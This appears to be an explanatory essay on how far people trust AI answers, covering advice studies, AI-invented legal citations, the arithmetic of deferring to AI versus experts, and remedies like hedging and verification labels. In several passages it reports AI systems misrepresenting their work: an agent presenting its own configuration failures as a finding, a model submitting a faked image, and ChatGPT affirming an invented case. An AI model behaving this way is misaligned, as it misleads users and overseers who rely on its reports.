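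It is hard to know how many users do that. Some people tag Grok to find out whether something is true, and others to embarrass an opponent in public. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that many Americans struggle to tell what is true and have little confidence in traditional sources, so an instant verdict is appealing whether or not it is well written. In an experiment by Renault and colleagues, American adults who saw AI fact-checks changed their beliefs about as much as people in studies of professional fact-checks. Reputation mattered along political lines. Republicans and Democrats responded differently once they knew a verdict came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. If people trusted the verdicts because they believed AI is smarter than everyone, both parties should have responded to Grok in the same way.

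### Following a chatbot's personal advice

The largest study of what people do with AI advice in their own lives comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group discussed their hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned to say whether they had followed the advice.

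Of those who had discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o, 75.6% said they had acted on its advice. The researchers had told them clearly that the advice came from an LLM and should be treated with caution, so a warning of the usual kind did not put most people off. In the comparison group, where people chatted about their hobbies, 59.5% said they had acted on GPT-4o's suggestions, which it gave even when nobody had asked for help with a problem.

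People followed advice about their problems more often than suggestions about their hobbies, by 16 points. The study didn't compare the AI with a friend, a leaflet or a careers adviser, so it doesn't show whether people would have followed those less readily. Luettgau and colleagues call the rate surprising because earlier research found that people often resist advice from algorithms. But much of that research asked people for numerical estimates, so following the advice meant giving up their own answer. By contrast, someone who asks how to sleep better and is told to go to bed at the same time every night may already have meant to do that.

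The figures are also self-reported. Someone who remembers the chat fondly, or guesses what the researchers hope to hear, could say yes after going to bed early only once. All the groups had the same opportunity to exaggerate, so exaggeration affects the 75.6% figure more than the difference between the groups.

Luettgau and colleagues see it as a sign of poor judgement that people followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, more than 60% of the time. They used an LLM to rate how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming the advised action was. Among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% followed the advice, the lowest rate for any level of severity.

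Whether that was excessive depends on how good the advice was, and most of it seems to have been safe. An automated filter, trained on the judgements of clinicians, career coaches and counsellors, checked every message before participants saw it. The researchers later found that only 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages were potentially harmful, and the filter had stopped those. If nearly all the advice was sensible, participants had no strong reason to be more selective when more was at stake. Including some bad advice would have tested their judgement better, but the researchers could hardly give bad advice to people with real problems.

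Advice can be safe without being useful. Right after the chat, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, and by the follow-up the groups did not differ in well-being. People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but this was just as true of hobby advice. The reason may only be that people who are ready to change something in their lives tend both to act on suggestions and to feel better. By this measure, people overrated GPT-4o's advice. Still, advice about asking for a pay rise, for example, can be sound even if it doesn't measurably improve well-being within three weeks.

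The study offers little support for fluency as the cause. People who followed the advice had received messages of about the same length as people who didn't, whereas longer explanations had made participants more confident in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. Giving GPT-4o personal details about the user reliably raised the follow rate, from 73.6% to 77.7%, probably because the advice then fitted better. Followers also tended to be more experienced with chatbots, which is evidence against the idea that hype mostly misleads newcomers, unless experienced users had learned to ask for things they could use. People also seem to notice poor reasons. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which they seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with a bad justification.

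### Lawyers and invented cases

Courts provide the clearest examples of excessive trust, because a legal citation is either real or not, checking it takes minutes, and lawyers have a duty to do so. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions about filings that contained material invented by AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 at the end of December 2025, with about 90% of the decisions from that year. By 10 October 2026 the total had tripled to 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026).

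The list also includes people who represented themselves, whom Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, left out when it studied who files such documents. They may have no legal database to search and no training in reading citations, so their trust is easier to excuse. In some entries, the use of AI is an inference. Charlotin lists the AI tool only as "implied" for a British immigration case from November 2025, in which a lawyer cited one invented case and misrepresented four others. Looking up the names would have exposed the invented case, but finding the four misrepresentations required reading the cases.

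The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a New York court decided in June 2023. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer whose client was suing an airline, had used ChatGPT to look for precedents, and it made them up. According to the court's decision, he didn't catch this because he believed that the website "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own". He had taken ChatGPT for a kind of search engine. When he couldn't find one of the cases, he assumed ChatGPT had found it somewhere he couldn't look, and when he asked whether the case was real, ChatGPT answered that it was.

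Schwartz's trust was excessive by any definition, because he had a warning sign and explained it away. Reputation played a part, but it was a reputation for looking things up, which has little to do with superhuman intelligence. People trust a library catalogue to list real books without thinking it brilliant. Fluency also helped, because the invented cases had believable names, courts and dates. We should be cautious about these explanations, however, because a lawyer facing punishment will find it easier to say he was fooled than to admit he didn't bother to check.

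Ignorance is also a poor explanation for the 2026 cases. By then, lawyers had seen three years of headlines about colleagues in trouble, yet the number of cases kept rising. Some may have believed that only ordinary chatbots had the problem. Specialist legal research tools look up documents before they answer, which ought to help, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found they still hallucinate 17% to 33% of the time. A lawyer who pays for a professional product might trust it for much the same reason that an airline's customer trusts the airline's chatbot.

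Haste and divided work probably explain much of the rest. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 California case, one lawyer used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who put its contents into a brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. Each may have assumed that somebody else had, in which case the misplaced trust was partly in a colleague. Michael Wilner, the retired judge handling the dispute, wrote that he had been "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" by the cases in the brief, but when he looked them up to learn more, he found that some didn't exist.

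Wilner's experience is about as close as the court records come to showing the effect of fluent writing. A well-argued brief impressed an experienced reader who had no idea that AI was involved. But being impressed made him look more closely, and he found the problem as soon as he did. The lawyers had the same text and the same means of checking it, so the writing alone can't explain the difference between them.

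### The checks that leave no trace

The court cases come to light only when an AI has invented a citation, the person filing it has missed the error, and a judge or an opponent has caught it. Lawyers who check an invented case and delete it leave no record, and neither do those who file a real case from a chatbot without looking it up.

So the same number of scandals can come from very different habits. Imagine 10,000 lawyers who each take one citation from a chatbot.

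| Invented numbers | Careful lawyers, worse AI | Careless lawyers, better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Citations the AI invents | 5% | 0.5% |
| Lawyers who check | 9,000 | None |
| Invented citations found and removed | 450 | 0 |
| Invented citations filed | 50 | 50 |
| Real citations filed without a check | 950 | 9,950 |

A court would see 50 invented citations in either case, even though nine lawyers in ten check in the first column and none do in the second, where they get away with it 99.5% of the time. We can't tell from Charlotin's count, or from its growth, which column is closer to the truth. Lawyers may be checking less, but more of them may be using AI, and judges and opponents have certainly learned what to look for.

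Polls also don't show whether people rely on AI too much. Quinnipiac found that 20% of Americans have used AI for medical advice, but its figure doesn't show how many of them then called a doctor, how many were right to follow what they read, or how many ignored good advice because they distrust AI. Asking people directly would help only a little, because few would want to admit that they believed a chatbot without checking, and someone who still believes a false answer doesn't know there is a mistake to report.

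Courts could learn more than pollsters by taking a random sample of filings, looking up every citation, and asking each lawyer which ones came from AI and how they had checked them. This would show how often lawyers check AI citations and how often those checks fail. There is no similarly simple way to study people who ask AI about a rash at home and don't look into it further.

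## When is it reasonable to defer to an AI that outperforms people?

It is reasonable to defer to an AI when it is more likely to be right about your question than anyone else you could ask, and you don't know anything important that it has missed. AI now does better than human experts on some questions, but it is hard to know whether yours is one of them.

### What AI can and can't do

Some claims of superhuman ability are now true. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two numbers calculated from a square grid of numbers using similar formulas. As the grid gets bigger, the work of calculating the determinant grows at a manageable rate. The proofs show that the work for the permanent eventually outgrows any such rate. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson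 (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, points out that both proofs come with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This makes them more certain than journals normally require.

Mathematicians can accept a result that has a Lean certificate without taking an AI's word for it or being impressed by its prose, because software has checked the proof. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, some with Lean certificates. People had understood almost none of the proofs, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). One proof settled a problem that Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on for many years. She called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". The AI-written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis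 runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean (Aaronson, 2026). Reading one line a second without stopping would take more than six months, so anyone who accepts the proof is relying on the checker.

AI is much less reliable at ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index, the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 on 16.1% in July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) put Fable 5.2 at 41.3%, so the model still failed on most projects even though it had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last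 Theorem in 30 hours and solved two open problems in black hole physics.

The research organisation Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it gave AI models tasks from its own staff's work. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that needed judgement. When Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models, including newer versions of Fable and Astra, for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none met Epoch's standard for employees.

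Most people ask chatbots for answers rather than finished building designs, so these failure rates don't show how often a chatbot would be wrong about a tax rule. But Astra's mistake could easily mislead someone who knew only that it was brilliant at mathematics.

### Replacing your own judgement or adding to it

Philosophers disagree about how a person should treat the judgment of an epistemic authority. Lack and colleagues draw on the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who counts a source as an authority on a question if a rational person would judge it more likely than themselves to reach the right answer. Under her "pre-emption thesis", the authority's judgment replaces the person's own weighing of the evidence. On this view, if a doctor says a lump is harmless, the patient should adopt the doctor's opinion rather than average it with their own hunch.

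The arithmetic of following advice supports this, since someone who can't tell when a better judge is wrong does best by always following it.

On the rival view, an authority's word is one more piece of evidence, though often a very strong one. People who set aside all their own reasons could not reject an absurd answer. If a chatbot recommends taking 50 tablets an hour, a reader should refuse, however good its record. A defender of pre-emption could reply that such an answer shows the chatbot is not an authority on this question, so the thesis no longer applies. But the reader would still need to use their own judgement to notice that the answer is absurd.

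Whether to defer also depends on which evidence the AI has already taken into account. If a patient describes their symptoms and the AI weighs them properly, the patient would count them twice by adjusting its answer for the same symptoms. This favours pre-emption, where the AI's answer replaces the patient's own weighing of the evidence. But if the patient forgot to mention a medicine they take, the AI's answer can't replace that evidence, because it didn't take the medicine into account. A doctor would probably ask about other medicines and could see that the patient was sweating, while a chatbot may have only what the patient typed.

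Lack and colleagues accept that an AI can be a legitimate authority on a task if its users understand well enough what it does. Their example is a researcher who has an AI summarise articles, knowing that it doesn't verify them or find missing ones, and that the summary needs checking against the originals. This is sensible, but it is hardly deference, because the researcher still has to check the work. Requiring users to understand the AI also seems too strong if it means knowing how the system works, since patients trust doctors without knowing how their brains work. A good record on similar questions can be enough, provided users know which questions the record covers.

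Lack and colleagues' stronger objection is that such a record is often missing. They cite a systematic review of studies that claimed AI had surpassed clinicians, in which only a tiny fraction had a design that could support the claim. Much of that research tested older, specialised systems, so the review doesn't show that current LLMs are worse than doctors. Users also find it hard to build their own record. The owner of a washing machine soon learns how far to trust its predicted finishing time, because every wash shows whether the prediction was right. But a chatbot's user may ask about something different each time and never find out whether the answer was right.

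In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) raise another worry, about people who form a belief because of an AI's output, act on it and go on holding it, which they call belief offloading. They argue that people are answerable for their beliefs, and someone who has simply deferred to an AI may have no reason to give except that the AI said so. This objection applies to deference in general, since most people who know that antibiotics don't work on viruses couldn't explain why. It is stronger in politics and ethics, where people expect each other to give reasons.

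Guingrich and colleagues also point out that most LLM users rely on a few systems, so one update could shift many people's beliefs in the same direction. A doctor's mistaken belief mainly affects that doctor's patients, but a chatbot might repeat the same mistake to millions. Society therefore has a reason to want some people to keep judging for themselves, even if each of them would be right more often by deferring.

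### When an AI and an expert disagree

Suppose an AI answers a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and a human expert does so 85% of the time. Suppose also that "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right, and that the expert's mistakes are independent of the AI's. Out of 1,000 questions, both are right on 765, only the AI is right on 135, only the expert is right on 85, and both are wrong on 15.

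The person and the AI disagree on 220 questions, and the AI is right on 135 of those, or 61%. Without other evidence, a person should consider the AI's answer more likely to be right, but be much less sure of it than the AI's 90% record suggests. When the two agree, they are right 98% of the time.

A person who ignored the expert would be 90% sure of every answer. Someone who weighed both opinions would favour the same answers, but would know which ones were doubtful. If the AI says a chest pain is harmless and a doctor says it is an emergency, the AI is more likely to be right, but there is still a 39% chance of an emergency, so the patient should go to hospital. Zagzebski's thesis doesn't require ignoring a second authority, because it is about setting aside one's own reasons.

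A layperson's hunch matters much less. If someone who is right 60% of the time disagrees with the AI, the chance that the AI is right falls only from 90% to 86%. Pre-emption is therefore a good rule of thumb for people without special knowledge of the question.

Two independent experts who disagree with an AI can outweigh it, even if it is more accurate than either of them. If the AI is right 90% of the time and each expert 85%, the odds that the AI is right start at 9 to 1. Each expert who disagrees divides those odds by about 5.7 (85 ÷ 15). They fall to about 1.6 to 1 after one expert and 0.28 to 1 after two, which is a 22% chance that the AI is right. Over 1,000 questions, always following the AI gives 900 right answers. Asking a second expert about only the 220 questions on which the first disagrees with the AI, and going with the majority, gives 952.

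In practice, an AI and an expert may make the same mistakes, for instance because both learned from the same textbooks. In the table, the AI's accuracy stays at 90% and the expert's at 85%, and only how often they are wrong together changes.

| Both wrong, out of 1,000 questions | Disagreements | AI right when they disagree | Both right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (independent mistakes) | 220 | 61% | 98% |
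| 50 | 150 | 67% | 94% |
| 90 | 70 | 86% | 90% |

As the expert's and the AI's mistakes overlap more, the two disagree less often, and the AI is right in a larger share of their disagreements. Their agreement also becomes weaker evidence that an answer is right. In the last row, an answer that the expert has confirmed is hardly more likely to be right than the AI's answer alone.

A second AI may be an even less independent check, because it could have the same weaknesses as the first. 新智元 reports that when AI judges were tried in place of people for the Remote Labor Index, they overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate by a factor of almost three and Claude Opus 4.8's by a factor of about two and a half. Judging the work properly meant opening files in professional software and examining them as a client would, which the AI workers were also bad at.

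Even when an AI is more accurate overall, following the expert can be better in unusual cases. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 questions are about routine cases, where the AI is right 94% of the time, and 100 are about unusual ones, where it is right 54% of the time. It is still right 90% of the time overall. If the expert is right 85% of the time on both kinds, the AI is right in 73% of their disagreements about routine cases but only 17% of those about unusual ones. Following the AI on routine cases and the expert on unusual ones gives 931 right answers, compared with 900 from always following the AI.

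This works only if someone can recognise the unusual cases, and an expert who thinks every patient is unusual will lose the AI's advantage on routine ones. The judgement doesn't have to be very accurate, though. Switching to the expert raises accuracy by 31 percentage points on an unusual case and lowers it by 9 on a routine one, so switching improves overall accuracy whenever more than about 23% of the cases that seem unusual really are.

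### From one skill to another

A 90% record is useful only if it comes from questions like the one a person is asking. Lack and colleagues call it a "fallacy of composition" to infer general competence from success at a narrow task. The inference still has some value, because a model that is strong in one field is often strong in others. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall on Epoch AI's index of capabilities and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scores 164 to Fable's 167. Someone who chose Astra as a programming assistant because of its mathematics score would get a very good one, though not the best.

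The differences can be larger where quality is a matter of taste. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, recommends Fable 5.2 for the hardest tasks but prefers the cheaper Opus 5.5 for editing. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asked Fable 5.2 to recreate the poet W. H. Auden's notoriously hard 1941 literature course. Mollick thought the result would have taken people months, and found no major errors in it. But the first version was joyless, and when Mollick asked why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, Fable gave confident interpretations that took no account of what Auden had said. Fable fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. Mollick thinks such lapses have replaced simple errors and made-up facts as its main weakness. If so, readers who don't know the subject will find the remaining faults harder to see.

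An AI's success in mathematics is also a poor guide to the quality of its advice, because a computer can check a proof but not whether someone should leave their job. Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks often cover only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on those benchmarks. AI's most impressive scores may therefore exaggerate how well it answers questions that are hard to grade.

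Experts can often check an AI's ideas before relying on them. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect all the points in a network, a classic problem. They wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated all the main ideas, and that they had then carefully verified and simplified the work. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to have an operation usually can't check the answer this way.

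Even an AI that is good at a task may not report honestly on its own work. In one Remote Labor Index project, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked image of a 3D model, and the only way to detect this was to open the model and inspect its shape. A more capable system may be better at making a failure look like a success. An AI's record on problems with checkable answers is weak evidence of how it will behave when nobody can check, although people tend to expect a more intelligent AI to have better motives.

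### The cost of trusting too little

People also make avoidable mistakes when they ignore an AI that is more accurate than they are. In the example above, an expert who never deferred to the AI would get 50 more questions wrong out of 1,000 than one who always did. A lay person who is right 60% of the time would get 300 more wrong. If the questions were about which symptoms need urgent treatment, these mistakes could be as harmful as believing a chatbot's false answer. They are also harder to notice, because there is no public record of people who ignored good advice.

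In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, many participants would have earned more by betting on the statistical model instead of themselves. People can also trust an AI too little and too much at the same time. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only the AI's answers accepted about half of the wrong ones and rejected 39% of the right ones. Each wrong rejection cost them as much as each wrong acceptance.

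Distrusting AI can do harm in mathematics too. Aaronson mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had assumed in many other results. A researcher who dismissed the refutation because it came from an AI might spend years building on a false assumption. Aaronson expects some people to deny that AI could have proved VP ≠ VNP, and to use trivial features of the Lean code as an excuse. He treated the AI results as evidence about a bigger open question, whether P ≠ NP. The refutation had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and the new proofs raised it to 96%.

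Distrust can also outlast the reasons for it. Someone who has avoided chatbots since catching one inventing a citation in 2023 is judging systems that have improved a great deal. In October 2025, the best AI agent failed at 39 out of every 40 Remote Labor Index projects. Thirteen months later, Fable 5.2 succeeded at about two in five.

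## What helps people trust AI answers only as far as they deserve?

To judge a remedy for excessive trust, we need to know how much less often it makes people follow an AI's wrong answers, and how much less often it makes them follow the right ones. A warning that makes people reject everything stops them from following wrong answers, but they lose the right ones too. Few of the remedies that researchers have tested substantially reduce reliance on wrong answers while preserving reliance on right ones. The most successful one told people straight away whether they were right, which rarely happens outside a laboratory.

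### Feedback and money

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people who had a bonus and instant feedback rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for people who had neither. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

Everyone who got the bonus also got the feedback, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped. The film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that money alone does less, since it gives people a reason to be careful but doesn't help them see which answers are wrong. In one experiment, reminders of the 10-cent reward and penalty before every question raised the share of right answers from 11% to 16% among people who could ask the AI. The share of questions they declined rose from 2% to 8%, but they would still have done better to decline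 every question.

Feedback can also backfire. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback made people less likely to follow an advisor that had always been wrong, but more likely to accept a mistake from one that had always been right. People were sensibly learning how reliable the advisor was, but knowing that an advisor is usually right doesn't help them spot a rare error.

People get no such feedback on most real questions. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* that doctors often never find out whether a diagnosis was right, and that financial advisers may wait months or years to see how an investment turns out. Someone whose rash fades after they follow a chatbot's advice doesn't know whether it would have faded anyway. Even a person who checks the answers may learn little. If a chatbot is right 95%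 of the time, someone who looks up ten of its answers has about a 60% chance of finding no mistakes.

### Answers that admit doubt

An AI could instead warn people whenever it gives a doubtful answer. People respond to such wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". These warnings help only if the AI hedges more when it is wrong.

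Kim and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with 404 Americans, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Some had only a web search. The others also saw an answer from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, which was wrong on half the questions. In some answers, the researchers replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" for one group, and with an impersonal phrase such as "It's unclear, but it seems" for another.

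People who saw the "I'm not sure" version got 73% of the questions right, and people who saw no hedges got 64%. But people with no AI got 74%, so the hedges only offset the harm done by a very unreliable AI. The hedges also made people less keen to use the system, which gives companies a reason to leave them out.

Numbers and colours could also show uncertainty. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people similar medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the argument, a third saw the doubtful words shaded red, and a fourth saw none of these.

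The table shows these results alongside Shaw and Nave's. The figures for Kim and colleagues compare hedged with unhedged answers within the same group of people. They follow from the published accuracy rates, because anyone who gets a yes-or-no question wrong when the AI is wrong has given the same answer as the AI.

| Remedy | Followed wrong answers | Followed right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus and feedback (Shaw and Nave) | 80% → 58% | 88% → 92% |
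| "I'm not sure, but" (Kim and colleagues) | 56% → 48% | 92% → 89% |
| "It's unclear, but" (Kim and colleagues) | 67% → 52% | 95% → 83% |
| One score for the answer (Villavicencio and colleagues) | 52% → 55% | 83% → 77% |
| A score for each step (Villavicencio and colleagues) | 52% → 52% | 83% → 82% |
| Doubtful words shaded (Villavicencio and colleagues) | 52% → 57% | 83% → 89% |

Adding "I'm not sure" made people about 8 percentage points less likely to follow wrong answers and 3 points less likely to follow right ones. Hedging every answer this way would make people more accurate only if the AI was wrong on more than about 26% of questions. For "It's unclear", the figure is about 43%. These are rough estimates from a small experiment, but they show why a hedge that helped when a 2023 system was wrong half the time could make people less accurate when a system is wrong 5% of the time. A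 better AI needs to save its hedges for the answers most likely to be wrong. Kim and colleagues say the hedges in their experiment were poorly matched to the errors, so better-placed ones might have helped more. Steyvers and colleagues found a similar benefit when they looked only at replies whose wording matched the model's internal confidence.

The displays in the study by Villavicencio and colleagues did not make people detectably more accurate. Shading the doubtful words made people agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, possibly because a few red words make the rest of a paragraph look safe. The step-by-step scores seem to have replaced checking. People who saw them clicked on a source link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no scores, and they searched the web less too. They were no less accurate, but they were less sure of their own answers.

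Most chatbots use a simpler kind of hedge, a standing notice that they can make mistakes. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested such a notice on 400 people, who answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and estimated the number of objects in photographs. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was bad as often as good, and then answered again. One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify it. Another group saw the model's uncertain words in red, and a third saw the reasoning without the final answer.

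On the LSAT questions, only the reminder clearly improved the ratio of how often people followed good advice to how often they followed bad advice. None of the three remedies made people's final answers measurably more accurate. The ratio can also be misleading. If people follow 60% of good advice and 40% of bad advice, the ratio is 1.5. If a warning cuts those figures to 30% and 15%, the ratio rises to 2, even though people now follow only half as much good advice.

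Other evidence on warnings is less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which warnings about AI's fallibility lowered people's trust in the system but didn't stop them from relying on particular misleading articles. A randomised trial on Blanchard and colleagues' reading list is titled "'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail". A notice under every answer doesn't help people tell which answers are wrong, and they may soon stop reading it.

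### When an AI declines to answer

An AI could stay silent when it is unsure. This protects people from the wrong answers it withholds, but it might make the wrong answers it still gives more persuasive, because people could assume that an AI that sometimes stays silent is sure whenever it answers.

When an AI declines some questions, it is reasonable to trust its other answers more if it tends to decline the questions it would get wrong. Suppose an AI would get 80 of 100 questions right, and people follow 80% of its answers, including 16 wrong ones. If it declines 20 questions, 12 of which it would have gotten wrong, it is right on 72 of the other 80, or 90%. It then deserves more trust, and even if people follow every remaining answer, they accept only 8 wrong ones. But if it picks the 20 questions at random, it is still right only about 80% of the time, and trusting it more is a mistake.

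The experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, published in October 2026, tested the effect of an AI withholding advice at random. 455 people made eight personal-finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. They chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds. The AI advised one group on every decision. It declined to advise the other group on two decisions, after the researchers had told people that it would give advice when its input was likely to help. On the last two decisions, both groups got advice that differed from what they had chosen.

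The effect of the AI's silence depended on how expert people thought they were. Among the 115 who rated their financial skill highest, 53% of those whose AI had sometimes stayed silent took its advice on the last two decisions, compared with 38% of those whose AI had always advised. Among everyone else, the figures were 68% and 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. Across the whole sample, the two changes roughly cancel out.

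Silence doesn't seem to have made the AI look more credible, since the self-rated experts had about the same confidence in its recommendations in both groups. But their willingness to take its advice changed differently over time. When their first choice was poor, experts who got constant advice took it 57% of the time at the start and 41% later, while those who got occasional silence went from 61% to 67%. Wolczynski and colleagues think that constant advice tires confident people, who did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes stayed silent. However, the researchers estimate that the reduced effort accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points.

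All the advice in this experiment was sound, so accepting more of it was never a mistake. The experiment therefore can't show whether people who trust an AI that sometimes stays silent are also more likely to accept its errors when it does give advice. It suggests that silence could help with the opposite problem, experts ignoring good advice, but that it may put off some of the people who most want help.

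### Bold text and verified claims

Another approach is to show people what to check. Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, showed 338 American students a patient's hospital discharge instructions beside GPT-4o's version of them. Half the AI versions were accurate, and half had wrong medical details in three places. Some students saw key parts of the AI's text in bold. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 563 online workers, doubling the number of errors and making sure that every error was in bold.

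People trusted the accurate versions more, but the bold text had no detectable effect on trust. In the larger experiment, it changed average trust by no more than about 0.1 points on a five-point scale, in either direction. This is weaker evidence against highlighting than it seems. If bold text helped people compare the two documents, it should have raised trust in the accurate versions and lowered it in the inaccurate ones, and those changes could cancel out in the average. The published analysis doesn't test for that pattern directly. In addition, half the questions on the larger experiment's trust scale were about AI tools in general, and one faulty summary might not change how people answer those.

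Zhang and colleagues tried showing people how much of a text someone had verified. Participants rated unlabelled false summaries at 6.28 out of 10 and true ones at 5.78. When the same participants saw summaries beside a panel that listed sources and gave a count of verified claims, such as "5/5", their ratings averaged 3.93 for false summaries and 8.08 for true ones. A plain "Made with AI" banner changed the ratings less, to 5.04 for false summaries and 6.70 for true ones.

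This is the largest improvement of any display described here, and both numbers moved in the right direction. But the panel was always right because the researchers knew which summaries were false and set it by hand. They also tested software that could produce such a score, using 200 AI answers. It scored a randomly chosen good answer above a randomly chosen false one about 54% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. One reason for the poor result is that the web contains plenty of support for popular misconceptions. People might trust a nearly useless panel as much as they trusted the accurate one, which would make false answers more convincing.

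A simpler part of the software did a little better, at 60%. It ran the same question through the model five times and lowered the answer's score if the replies contradicted one another. This method can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

### Answering before the AI does

People can also commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, Dolan (2026) reports Shaw's advice that where people want to protect their own skills, they should work out an answer first and then use AI to challenge or refine it.

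According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), methods that make people think first reduce overreliance on AI in single decisions more reliably than explanations do. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations helped only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem. But three methods that make people think first failed in a study of 373 people who judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. They failed particularly with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who most need the help. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that adds them may lose customers to one that doesn't.

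Everyone in the experiments by Jones and colleagues wrote down an answer before hearing the advisor's, and many still abandoned right answers for wrong ones. Answering first lets people compare their answer with the AI's, but they still have to judge which is better. It might be more helpful to people who work through the problem than to people who guess.

What people do before they consult an AI may matter in longer tasks as well. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study of 77 people who did a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip with an LLM that the researchers had made unreliable. People who accepted few of its errors tended to read the task carefully first, while those who accepted many tended to skip that step and copy whole paragraphs, sometimes despite doubts. The researchers only observed these habits, so careful reading may be a sign of a careful person rather than the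 cause of the better results.

### Knowing about AI and depending on it

If people trust AI too much because they misunderstand it, teaching them about it should help. Some evidence supports this. Tully, Longoni and Appel reported in 2025 that people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it. These people were more likely to find AI magical, though they didn't think it was more capable or more ethical than other people did. This is close to the hypothesis that claims of superhuman intelligence may lead people to trust AI too much.

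Greater AI literacy may not help people judge how well they do with AI. Researchers at Aalto University in Finland ran two experiments in which about 500 people solved LSAT logic problems, some with ChatGPT and some without, and estimated how well they had done. The researchers promised extra money for accurate estimates. People did better with ChatGPT but overestimated their results, and HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that those who considered themselves more AI-literate overestimated the most. Most people asked ChatGPT only once per problem, and often pasted in the question and accepted the reply.

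Both findings can be true. Tully and colleagues measured what people knew and whether they wanted to use AI, while the Aalto participants judged their own literacy, and people who overrate their knowledge of AI may overrate their test scores too. Neither study measured how often people followed wrong answers. Someone can understand how an LLM predicts the next word without knowing whether it has solved a particular problem correctly. Zhang and colleagues also cite research in which AI literacy didn't reliably lead people to check facts.

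Habit may matter more than knowledge. In both experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, people who said they depended more on AI tools distinguished less between accurate and inaccurate health information. In the larger experiment, people of average dependence trusted the accurate version 0.2 points more than the inaccurate one. For people whose dependence was one point above average, the published figures imply slightly more trust in the inaccurate version. Some of this pattern may come from people who tend to agree with any questionnaire statement, since agreeing raised their scores for both dependence and trust.

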